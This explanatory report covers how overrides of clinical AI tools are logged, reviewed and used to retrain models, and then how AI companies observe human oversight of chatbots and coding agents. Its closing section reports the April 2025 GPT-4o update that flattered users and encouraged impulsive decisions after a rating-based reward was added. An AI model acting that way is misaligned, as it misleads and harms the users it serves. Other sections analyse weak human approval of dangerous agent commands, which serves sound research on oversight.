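The American College of Radiology (2024), the main professional body for American radiologists, launched a registry for this purpose, Assess-AI, in November 2024. It collects AI results, patient and scan details, and information from the radiologist's report. According to the college's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, hospitals can see how often the AI and the report agree for each algorithm and use, with monthly updates. They can also compare themselves with other facilities but cannot see another organisation's figures.

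These comparisons could help distinguish a faulty model from a faulty deployment. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* list scanning equipment, scanning protocols and software versions among the things the registry monitors. If agreement falls at one hospital after it buys a new scanner, the scanner is a likely cause. If agreement falls at every hospital after a software update, the developer should look at the model. Fox reports in *American College of Radiology launches AI quality registry* that AI developers can use the registry too, so they may not have to wait for each hospital to send its findings.

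However, agreement does not show that the AI was right, because the radiologist may have missed the same thing or trusted a wrong result and copied it into the report. The comparison is more informative if the radiologist wrote the report before looking at the AI's result, as one Brisbane consultant usually did. If a registry recorded when the radiologist opened the result, reviewers could analyse those reports separately.

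A hospital can also use the comparison to catch radiologists' mistakes. For example, it could look for scans where the AI flagged a probable brain bleed, the radiologist reported none, and nobody had opened the AI's result. The radiologist could then look again while there was still time to treat the patient.

The same kind of record is useful outside radiology. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) cites records from the pilot in Texas, where the AI approved 62% of requests and clinician review raised the total to 84%. The reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the AI's non-approvals. Some may have had information that the AI lacked, so not every reversal was necessarily an AI mistake. If Medicare had kept only the final decisions,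 nobody could have identified the reversals or asked whether the AI was wrong.

### The American rule on exporting feedback

American hospitals generally buy health-record software that meets federal certification standards because some Medicare programmes require it. One standard, from a rule known as HTI-1, covers clinicians' feedback on decision support. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health information technology association, the software must let a limited group of users export feedback in a form that other software can process. The export includes the advice or alert, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any feedback from the user.

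These fields cover much of what a reviewer needs, but they leave out visits in which the tool could have run but did not. They also omit the patient's final treatment, which the hospital would have to find elsewhere in its records. The standard covers only what the software can do, so it does not require anyone to read the export.

The feedback requirement still applies in early December 2026, and it will probably survive the changes due later that month. ONC, the federal office responsible for certification, published a new rule, HTI-5, on 28 October. Most of its provisions take effect 60 days after publication, or about 28 December (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists what the rule removes from the decision support standard, and the list does not include feedback export.

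HTI-5 removes the duty to show users how a predictive tool was developed and tested, and the developer's duty to manage the tool's risks. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued, among other things, that clinicians rarely opened this information during care and that compliance discouraged investment. But hospital committees could also use the information to check whether a tool performed as its developer promised.

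Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write these requirements into their contracts and keep their own records of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. A contract could also specify who at the developer receives reports of mistakes and how soon they must reply. Otherwise a hospital that finds a fault may have nobody to report it to.

### Surveillance and legal risk

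A detailed log can also be used against the clinician. Suppose a doctor dismisses a correct sepsis warning and the patient dies. The log contains the warning, the doctor's name, the time and perhaps a rude comment about the software. A manager could use it in a disciplinary hearing, and the family's lawyer could ask a court for it.

Clinicians who fear this may learn to hide their disagreement. They could click "accept" and follow their own plan, or choose the vaguest reason on the menu. Reviewers would see fewer overrides and might conclude that the tool had improved.

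It is hard to know how common this would be. At the two health systems that Rubins and colleagues studied, about 50,000 users left override comments, including "STOP SHOWING ME THIS. STOP." Many clinicians were evidently willing to complain in a system that recorded who they were. But some may not have realised that anyone read the comments, and the total excludes those who were too worried to write one.

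Clinical software often logs alerts and clicks, so removing the comment box would not remove the legal risk. A doctor who dismissed a warning for a good reason may be better off with that reason on record, because a note such as "95% is normal at this altitude" is a stronger defence than an unexplained click. But if the reason turns out to be wrong, the record could make the doctor's position worse.

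Making the log anonymous would protect clinicians but prevent reviewers from asking them questions. Without a name, the team could not have asked the clinician at the small hospital why the "primary team" alert was unhelpful. A reasonable compromise is to replace names with codes in the data that reviewers and developers see. Someone who does not manage the clinicians could keep the list matching codes to names and contact clinicians when necessary.

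Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt stored the ratings outside the patient's record. This keeps complaints about software out of the chart, but does not by itself prevent their use in court. American law protects some safety analyses that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations, but not the original patient record. A hospital should therefore get legal advice before promising clinicians that their comments are confidential.

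A hospital can't promise to ignore a clinician who is putting patients in danger, so it should explain in advance when a reviewer would have to tell a manager. It can more safely promise not to rank or discipline anyone on the basis of overrides that nobody has reviewed. Penda's ranking gave clinicians a reason to comply even with mistaken warnings. A hospital can estimate how often the tool fails without using clinicians' names.

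If the log includes the final decision, it can help show whether clinicians have begun to hide their disagreement. A clinician who clicks "accept" on a recommended antibiotic and then prescribes something else may simply have changed her mind. But if such mismatches become more common and recorded disagreement drops just after managers start asking about overrides, the drop is probably due more to the managers' questions than to any change in the tool.

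## Training models on overrides

A hospital that logs the tool's advice, the clinician's decision and the reason for any disagreement is collecting people's choices between two options, which developers of language models usually pay for. It could use these choices to retrain the model as well as to find individual faults. But clinicians also override good advice, as they did in most of the refusals that reviewers examined in the AI Consult trial, so a model trained to treat every override as a correction will learn their mistakes too.

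### From an override to a training example

In the visit with the oxygen reading, AI Consult recommended sending the patient to hospital, but the officer treated her for a cold. A training example made from this visit would describe a patient with a cough, a runny nose and an oxygen level of 95%, list both actions, and mark treatment at home as the better one.

Developers commonly learn from such pairs with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each action a score, called its reward, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If s is the patient's state, r the tool's recommendation and a the clinician's action, then:

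P(a preferred to r) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−[R(s, a) − R(s, r)]))

If two actions have equal rewards, the clinician has a 50% chance of choosing each. If one action's reward is one point higher, the chance of choosing it rises to 73%, and at two points higher it rises to 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the clinicians' recorded choices as probable as possible. If they chose treatment at home in 88 of 100 such visits, its reward would end up about two points higher than the alternative's.

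The reward model calculates these scores from the details of the case, so a pair from one patient also changes the scores for similar patients. This lets a correction carry over to other patients, but it can include some the correction doesn't fit. The officer's notes did not mention altitude, so a model trained on them might also learn to disregard a reading of 95% at sea level, where it deserves more attention.

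*NPO* (Gaikwad and Doke, 2025) uses a cruder method for software that recommends repairs in data centres. It scores an override as 1 (complete error), a "like" as 0 (no error) and a skipped recommendation as 0.2 to 0.4, regardless of who responded or why. The error score fell with training, but the test used simulated operators who overrode recommendations that were far from the right answer, whereas real clinicians override for many other reasons.

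### Why an edit is worth more than a refusal

Suppose a tool recommends 20 mg of a drug. If the doctor rejects the recommendation and the log does not record what she did instead, the model can learn only that she preferred something else. If the log shows that she prescribed a different drug, the developer has a pair to train on, made up of the rejected prescription and the preferred one. If she changes the dose to 10 mg, the pair also suggests that the tool chose the right drug but too high a dose.

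*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways writing and coding assistants can learn from a user's edits. The model can imitate the edited text, learn to prefer it to the original, or learn to reduce the amount of editing needed. Imitation is risky if the user fixed only the worst part, because the model will copy whatever is still wrong. Learning a preference requires only that the edit was an improvement. In tests with simulated users, a combination of methods did better than any one alone.

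The cost of an edit, which Misra and colleagues measure by how much of the text changed, would be the least reliable of these signals in medicine. Correcting "10 mg" to "1 mg" removes one character but prevents a tenfold overdose, while a doctor might rewrite a whole paragraph because she dislikes its tone.

### A proposal for learning from clinicians

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a much fuller scheme for clinical tools. They work for a company called Altitude and developed the scheme from one live deployment. They report no results from using it and say only that validation is under way.

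Singh and colleagues' main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The tool recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that cuts hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. The patient's primary care clinician instead refers the patient to a cardiologist, which delays the treatment. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons for an override and propose a different response to each.

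| Type of override | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the clinician knows something the tool does not | The patient has admitted not taking her medicines | The information about patients that the model receives |
| Judgement: the clinician has the same information but disagrees | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because of a potassium level of 5.6 | The reward model |
| Workflow: the clinician agrees but cannot act now | There is no time to explain the drug in this visit | Nothing, and leave the case out of the training data |
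| Protocol: a local rule takes priority | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The information about the organisation that the model receives |
| Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on this drug | The estimate of that clinician's capability, and perhaps the support on offer |

The Nairobi override belongs in the context row. The software lacked information about the clinic's altitude, but its general tendency to refer patients with low oxygen may have been sound.

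Clinicians do not sort their overrides into these types, so another model would have to infer the type from the clinician's action, their earlier overrides, how colleagues responded to similar advice, and any stated reason. Some of these inferences will be poor. For example, a nurse who refers a patient because she has never prescribed the drug may leave the same record as a doctor who refers one because of something the patient told him.

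To allow for differences in skill, Singh and colleagues add a weight to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to r) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w × [R(s, a) − R(s, r)]))

w = constant + slope × capability

A clinician's capability score runs from 0 to 1 and can differ between areas of medicine, so it may be high for diabetes and low for heart failure. The higher the score, the more the clinician's choices affect the rewards.

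Nobody knows these capabilities in advance, so the procedure estimates them together with the rewards:

1. Make a rough first estimate of each clinician's capability from qualifications, experience and specialty. For the first four to eight weeks, count all overrides equally.
2. Train the reward model, giving more weight to the choices of more capable clinicians.
3. Keep the reward model fixed and re-estimate each clinician's capability from how well the model predicts his or her choices.
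4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
5. Check the result against the outcomes of patients whose records played no part in the training. If the actions that the model prefers go with worse outcomes, reject it and start again with stronger initial assumptions about capability.

The procedure works only if clinicians differ in skill. Singh and colleagues imagine a clinic network where experienced doctors override the heart-failure advice 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. They would conclude that the advice is usually right and that the less experienced clinicians need help with it. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the percentages could also arise if the groups treated different kinds of patients, or if the experienced doctors had stopped checking the advice.

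The rewards in this scheme also depend on how the clinic gets paid. A clinic that charges for each visit earns money from referrals, and Singh and colleagues argue that a model trained there would learn to recommend too many referrals. Altitude has an interest in this argument because its deployment runs under contracts that pay for patients' results. The argument is still plausible, since the model can learn only from what clinicians do, whatever their motives.

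### When good advice is hard to follow

Singh and colleagues designed the weights to prevent what they call suppression bias, in which a model stops giving correct advice because too few clinicians feel able to follow it. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians, with a capability of about 0.2, override the advice to start the heart drug because they lack the skill. The other 15 accept it.

As a simplified example of how the weights might help, suppose the 15 who accept have a capability of 0.9, everyone who overrides makes the same referral, and the slope is 1. The model will select the action with the larger weighted total.

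| Weight for each clinician | 35 overrides | 15 acceptances | Action the model prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 35 | 15 | Refer |
| 0.1 + capability | 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 | 15 × 1.0 = 15 | Start the drug |
| 0.5 + capability | 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 | 15 × 1.4 = 21 | Refer |

The model keeps the correct advice when the constant is below 0.325 and drops it when the constant is higher, even though the clinicians, their choices and their capabilities are the same. Singh and colleagues require the constant to be above zero but do not recommend a value, so whether their remedy works depends on the value the developer chooses.

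A very small constant is also risky, because the model would then learn almost nothing from less experienced staff, who sometimes know things that specialists do not. A clinical officer in Nairobi has far less training than a consultant in London, but is more likely to know what a normal oxygen level is at 1,800 metres.

The formula also misrepresents lack of skill. As the weight approaches zero, a clinician's choices approach a coin toss, so under the formula even the least capable clinician should pick the better action at least half the time. An 80% override rate among inexperienced nurse practitioners can therefore count only as evidence against the advice, however small the weight. But people who lack confidence repeatedly avoid the difficult option, and the formula has no term for that. Labelling these cases as capability overrides would reduce their influence further, provided the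 model labels them correctly.

### Who counts as capable

The table gives the clinicians' capabilities, but the actual procedure estimates them from agreement with the reward model, which is itself trained on the clinicians' choices. Because of this circularity, the remedy can contribute to the problem it is meant to fix.

In the first weeks, all overrides count equally, so the same 50 clinicians favour referral by 35 to 15 and the reward model learns to prefer it. The model then predicts the choices of the 35 who refer very well and those of the 15 who start the drug badly. If the estimated capability of the 35 rises to 0.9 and that of the 15 falls to 0.2, adding a constant of 0.1 to each makes the next weighted count 35 to 4.5 in favour of referral. The procedure has made the suppression worse by making the 15 clinicians look incompetent, although they were correct.

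Good initial estimates could prevent this if the developer gave them enough weight. But then the clinicians' qualifications would largely determine the result, and their overrides would add little.

The same problem affects a specialist who correctly rejects advice that her colleagues accept, because the rejection lowers her estimated capability. One disagreement would have little effect if she agreed with the model about most other heart-failure patients. But if she is often right when the majority is wrong, the procedure will gradually stop learning from her.

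Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it, and that choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably help. A doctor who always refers heart-failure patients might be skilled and believe in referral, or he might be unsure of himself and afraid to start the drug, even though he thinks it is better. Watching him refer another thousand patients would not show which is true without some assumption from outside the data.

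Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and use the outcome check to address it. The check relies on an outside assumption few would dispute, that patients are better off alive and out of hospital. If patients do worse when clinicians take the action the model ranks highest, something is probably wrong with the model, however well it predicts what clinicians do.

The check is hard to carry out. Doctors may refer their sickest patients, who then do worse than others for reasons unrelated to the referral. Singh and colleagues accept that a developer would need statistical methods to separate cause from coincidence, but they leave these to others. Outcomes may also be missing because patients change insurers or go elsewhere for care. Hospital admissions and deaths are the easiest to track, while a slow decline at home may never be recorded. If a model fails the check, its developer learns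 little about which clinicians to trust instead. The proposed response is to restart with stronger initial assumptions, which again means relying on clinicians' qualifications.

Outcomes also depend on the tool already in use. Suppose a model estimates that a group of patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating, nurses treat them early, and only 10% deteriorate. A new model trained on these records would estimate the risk for such patients at 10%. If it replaced the old model, nurses might stop treating them early, and more of them would deteriorate. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses repeated updates of this kind and shows that a model's performance in practice can get worse even as the methods for fitting it improve.

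### Unthinking acceptance and shared habits

Singh and colleagues describe another clinician, early in her career, who accepts 95% of the tool's recommendations without really evaluating them. If the tool recommends whatever the reward model scores highest, the reward model will predict her choices almost perfectly, so step 3 of the procedure would rate her highly capable.

Outcome data could eventually reveal this if her patients did no better when she accepted recommendations than when she did not. Until then, training would count her clicks as endorsements of whatever the model already recommends. Singh and colleagues suggest starting with small weights and looking for clinicians whose responses hardly vary. A hospital that ranks its staff by compliance, as Penda did, would probably have more such clinicians.

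Careful experts can also mislead the model. If a hospital's senior doctors all trained in the same place and share an outdated habit, giving them more weight will teach the model that habit faster than equal weights would. Singh and colleagues warn that if respected doctors treat minority patients differently without a clinical reason, the model could learn to do the same, and their scheme does not yet include a safeguard against this. Comparing the model's advice with guidelines and with practice at other hospitals would catch some of these errors, as long as the habit is not universal.

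### Advice that vanishes

A model that has wrongly learned to stop giving some advice may have no way to detect the error. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation that has taught its clinicians to refer as few patients as possible to cardiologists. The clinicians override the tool's referral advice, the model lowers the score for that advice, and the tool stops suggesting referrals. A few patients who needed a referral get worse. Their visits produce no overrides because the advice never appeared, and their decline looks like the ordinary course of their disease.

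The usual indicators would all look healthy, with a low override rate, accurate predictions of clinicians' choices, and stable capability estimates. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally showing clinicians low-ranked advice and tracking recommendations the tool has stopped making.

Hospitals have already tried withholding advice that they predict clinicians will refuse. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a six-week pilot of a model that hid reminders about the shingles vaccine when they seemed to have little value or the clinician seemed unlikely to accept them. The number of reminders fell by 42.2%. Vaccine orders also fell, though the article calls the loss limited.

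That may be a worthwhile tradeoff in a clinic overrun with alerts. But a doctor's likely refusal is weak evidence that the patient does not need the vaccine. If the model always hides the reminder, the doctor has no chance to reconsider, and the hospital cannot learn whether he would have. Showing a random 5% of the reminders the model would otherwise hide would still spare doctors most of the interruptions and give the hospital some evidence.

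### Visits that supply no example

If a clinician never asks the tool for advice during a visit, there is no recommended action to pair with the one the clinician took, so the model learns only from cases in which someone chose to consult the tool.

Statisticians often correct for this kind of gap with inverse-probability weighting. They weight each observed case by 1 divided by the probability of observing it, so that it also represents similar cases they did not observe. Suppose clinicians consult a tool in 10% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and its advice is wrong in 5% of familiar cases and 20% of unfamiliar ones.

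| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Visits where the clinician consulted the tool | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Consultations with wrong advice | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Weight | 10 | 2 | |
| Weighted wrong advice | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Wrong advice makes up 24 of the 180 consultations, or 13.3%. After weighting, it makes up 80 of 1,000, or 8%, which is the true rate for all visits. A developer can apply the same weights to training examples, so that familiar cases influence the model in proportion to their share of all visits.

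The method becomes unreliable when clinicians hardly ever consult the tool. If they consulted it in just one of the 800 familiar cases, that case would have a weight of 800. The estimated failure rate would be 4% if the tool's advice in that case was right and 84% if it was wrong. If they never consulted it in familiar cases, the weight would be 1 divided by zero, which is undefined, and reweighting the unfamiliar cases would not show how often the tool fails in familiar ones. Waiting for more data does not help when the probability of consulting the tool really is zero, as *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* explains in the context of clinical trials.

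The weights can also be wrong if something outside the record influences the decision to consult. A doctor may ask for advice because the patient looks worse than expected from the recorded numbers. Two visits with identical notes would then have very different chances of a consultation, and the developer would not know.

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) avoid this problem by making part of the selection random. They trained three models on Stanford patients' records to predict the results of common blood tests, then simulated an alert against ordering tests with predictable results. When a doctor follows such an alert and skips the test, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The hospital then has results mainly for the patients whose predictions were least certain.

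In the simulation, this made the models' AUC look up to 20% lower than it was. A hospital might scrap a tool that was working as intended. Corbin and colleagues therefore propose withholding a random share of the alerts. If the hospital withholds 5%, doctors order those tests as usual, and the evaluation counts each of those results 20 times. The corrected figures matched the models' true performance on average, but they became less precise as the withheld share shrank.

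Randomly withholding advice to skip a blood test does little harm, but randomly withholding sepsis warnings would be much harder to justify. For a tool that clinicians have to open, the hospital can randomise more safely by showing the advice in a small share of the visits where nobody requested it. This causes some interruptions, but it gives every kind of visit a known chance of producing a training example. Shadow mode would avoid the interruptions, but clinicians wouldn't see the advice and so couldn't respond to it.

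Another approach is to estimate how likely people are to respond at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies a chatbot's answer only if they like it and are disposed to copy. They train one model for each probability, so that an uncopied answer does not automatically count as a bad one.

The copy rate gives only the product of the two probabilities. If users copy 20% of answers of a certain kind, they might like 80% of them and copy a quarter of those, or like 40% and copy half. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of these probabilities are correct, and they tested it on simulated feedback. A clinic could not safely assume that the estimates are correct, and a clinician who never opened the advice has no opinion of it to estimate.

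### Asking clinicians what the model should know

A developer can avoid many of these problems by asking clinicians directly. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using a model that predicts whether a man will survive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Although the model was trained on data from tens of thousands of patients, some of its predictions made no clinical sense. For certain input values, a more advanced tumour raised the predicted chance of survival with everything else unchanged.

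The researchers asked five clinicians how each of the model's inputs should affect survival. Based on the answers and further discussion with one specialist, they chose nine inputs, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival. They retrained the model with these rules built in. Its AUC stayed at 0.77, and the implausible bumps disappeared. When trained on only 100 or 200 patients, the model was more accurate with the rules than without them. Rules that contradicted clinical knowledge made it less accurate, so the benefit came from what the clinicians knew and not merely from a simpler model.

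In a second experiment, six clinicians compared the two models' reasoning for 216 patients without knowing how the models differed. The more the models differed, the more likely the clinicians were to prefer the one with the rules. This suggests that clinicians can give useful preferences about a risk model if they can see what drives its predictions. But only one clinician compared the models for each patient, so the study cannot show whether the clinicians would have agreed. The researchers also did not use the preferences for training.

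A survey like this does not depend on which patients a clinician happened to see or which button she pressed, but it can only capture rules that clinicians are able to state. "A more advanced tumour never improves survival" is easy to state, while the impression that a patient looks unwell is harder to put into words.

### When to repair instead of retrain

Developers can also learn from overrides without letting the overrides change the tool automatically. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how clinicians at Vanderbilt would respond to nearly three million alerts. They then turned the patterns into suggestions that people could read, such as not warning about painkillers in pregnancy when the patient is on the postnatal ward, because she has already given birth.

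The researchers classified 96 of the 1,727 suggestions as helpful. Staff had already made 76 of these changes, wholly or in part, and clinicians endorsed the other 20 in interviews. The yield was low partly because 425 of the suggestions concerned alerts that the hospital had since retired. The 96 helpful suggestions would have eliminated 9.3% of the alerts in the data.

The rejected suggestions show why a person needed to read them. One would have switched off an urgent alert about suicidal thoughts for staff in a psychiatric consultation department, because they seldom accepted it. Another would have stopped reminding nurses at one hospital to record children's weights. The clinicians consulted thought both patterns pointed to a need for staff training, but a model that hid unpopular alerts would have hidden both alerts.

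An earlier filter by some of the same researchers did work that way, though only on past data. It would have suppressed 54.1% of medication alerts, including 430 that clinicians had accepted, or 0.9% of all accepted alerts. That result is impressive if acceptance is the right measure of an alert's value, but it doesn't show how many of the suppressed alerts clinicians should have accepted but did not.

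For predictive models, a small adjustment can also be better than retraining. Recalibration corrects the size of the predicted risks without relearning how each input affects them. Its simplest form shifts every patient's risk up or down together, so the ranking of patients stays the same. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) compared this shift with full retraining, using a score based on American students' answers in 2015. With new answers from 250 students, the shift did better in all 50 repetitions of the test. Retraining lowered the AUC by about 0.04, presumably because 250 students include too few suicide attempts to re-estimate the whole model.

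*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* similarly reports that retraining never outperformed recalibration and often needed much more data to match it. A hospital with a few dozen reviewed overrides has far less data than either study used, so it should be slow to retrain a model.

The choice of repair should follow from what reviewers find:

- If they can name the fault, an analyst should change the rule, the prompt or the information that the model receives.
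- If the model ranks patients well but sets off too many alarms, the hospital should change the threshold.
- If the predicted risks are consistently too high or too low, the developer should recalibrate them.
- If the model ranks patients badly, or makes many confirmed errors that nobody can reduce to a rule, retraining is worth trying.

Retraining also requires examples from visits where nobody opened the advice, and a separate set of reviewed cases to test the retrained model. Without these, a fall in overrides could mean either that the advice has improved or that the model has only learned what clinicians will accept.

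Suppose reviewers read 30 overrides of warnings about one drug and find that all 30 patients were using it as eye drops. An analyst can exclude eye drops from the warning the same day, and anyone can check the change by reading it. A model retrained on those 30 cases might learn to exclude eye drops, or it might learn to warn less often about the drug in every form, including tablets.

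## What AI laboratories can see of human oversight

Some companies retrain their AI models on users' responses several times a day, using far more data than any hospital has. But they often know less than a clinic about what happens after the AI responds, because a company that runs a chatbot usually sees only what people do inside it. Penda could compare AI Consult's advice with the clinician's final notes and phone the patient a week later.

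An AI company's records could look exactly alike for a user who accepted an answer and one who rejected it. For example, two people might each ask for a spreadsheet formula and close the window after the first answer. One pastes the formula into her budget, where it works, while the other notices that the answer they got is wrong and asks a colleague.

### Signals and their gaps

| Signal | What the company learns | What it misses |
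|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the user liked the answer | Whether the answer was right, and what everyone who didn't rate it thought |
| Regenerated answer | The user wanted another version | What was wrong with the first, if anything |
| Edit | What the user changed inside the product | Changes made after copying the work elsewhere, and mistakes the user overlooked |
| Interruption | When the user stopped the AI | Often the reason, and whether it came too late |
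| Approval of an action | The user allowed it | Whether the user read it |
| Abandoned session | The time of the last message | Whether the user was satisfied, gave up or went to a competitor |

A company could greatly overestimate how well its product works if its data leave out abandoned sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit files and run commands. An AI model scored how well each session met the developer's requests, and the average was 73.2 out of 100. If the collection missed abandoned sessions that deserved a score of zero, and these made up 10% of all sessions, the true average would be 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

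Unlike a chatbot's logs, these logs also link each session to the code that the developer finally saved. About 59% of the code that agents wrote survived. The share was 65% when the agent wrote virtually everything and 56% when the developer contributed too. Yet an automated scanner found that the agents' solo work introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that developers wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have kept more of the agents' solo work because they checked it less.

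### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval and could interrupt the agent at any time. Privacy rules prevented staff from reading the sessions, so Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify them.

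People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the figures. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while someone using automatic approval has to interrupt it. Some of experienced users' extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals.

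The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who tried Claude Code and disliked it are missing from this group.

A user interrupting an AI agent is no more reliable a sign of error than a clinician overriding an AI tool. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7% the user had received enough help, and in 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Training the model to avoid interruptions would therefore penalise it for some sessions that had gone well.

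Anthropic knows much less about agents that other companies build on its models. It sees their individual actions but cannot reliably group them into sessions. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These figures are too high because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. But some customers may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

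### Whether fewer approvals mean less oversight

When people stop approving each action, the amount of oversight lost depends on how many bad actions they were stopping. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests. That could be reasonable, because most commands are harmless. To find out whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

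Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

This looks much like alert fatigue as Ray and colleagues define it. The experiment avoids the usual argument over which responses were appropriate, because the vendor knew the command was dangerous. But each tester saw only one such command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its automated check.

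The same users were much more critical of Claude Code's plans, rejecting 39% of them. Some users were probably refining their own ideas rather than correcting the agent's. Still, a plan appears once and covers the decisions a user cares about, while permission requests may interrupt the work dozens of times a day. People seem more willing to check an agent's work when they have one important thing to read.

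If approvals caught so little, people who stop giving them may lose little protection, but they aren't necessarily watching well in some other way. Anthropic's figures show how often users interrupt, but not how many dangerous actions they stop in time. The longest turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and someone who leaves an agent running that long may well be doing something else. An interruption also can't recover data the agent has already deleted, although only 0.8% of the actions in customers' products appeared irreversible.

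Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The experiment with the testers supports this argument, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. A better rule might require companies to plant harmless errors in test sessions and report how many their users catch, however those users supervise the agents.

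### Reviewing AI-written code

In most software companies, another programmer also reviews the code before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this second check at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) between January 2024 and April 2026.

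The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and people reviewed about 211 of them and left about 99 unreviewed.

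The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have read it carefully or not at all, and the same is true of a doctor who sends a patient an unedited draft.

Reviewers did not seem especially lax about AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

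The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But someone has to notice a problem and choose to undo the change, so the reversal rate is a poor measure of hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its use, so its reviewers may be under more strain than those elsewhere.

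### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure different qualities of an answer. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

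Suppose a candid answer scores higher on the main signal and a flattering one gets better ratings. The total reward is the main score plus a weight times the rating score.

| Answer | Main score | Rating score | Total if ratings have a weight of 0.5 | Total if ratings have a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.6 |

Training favours the candid answer until the weight passes 0.75 and then favours flattery, although the users' ratings stay the same. OpenAI did not say how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

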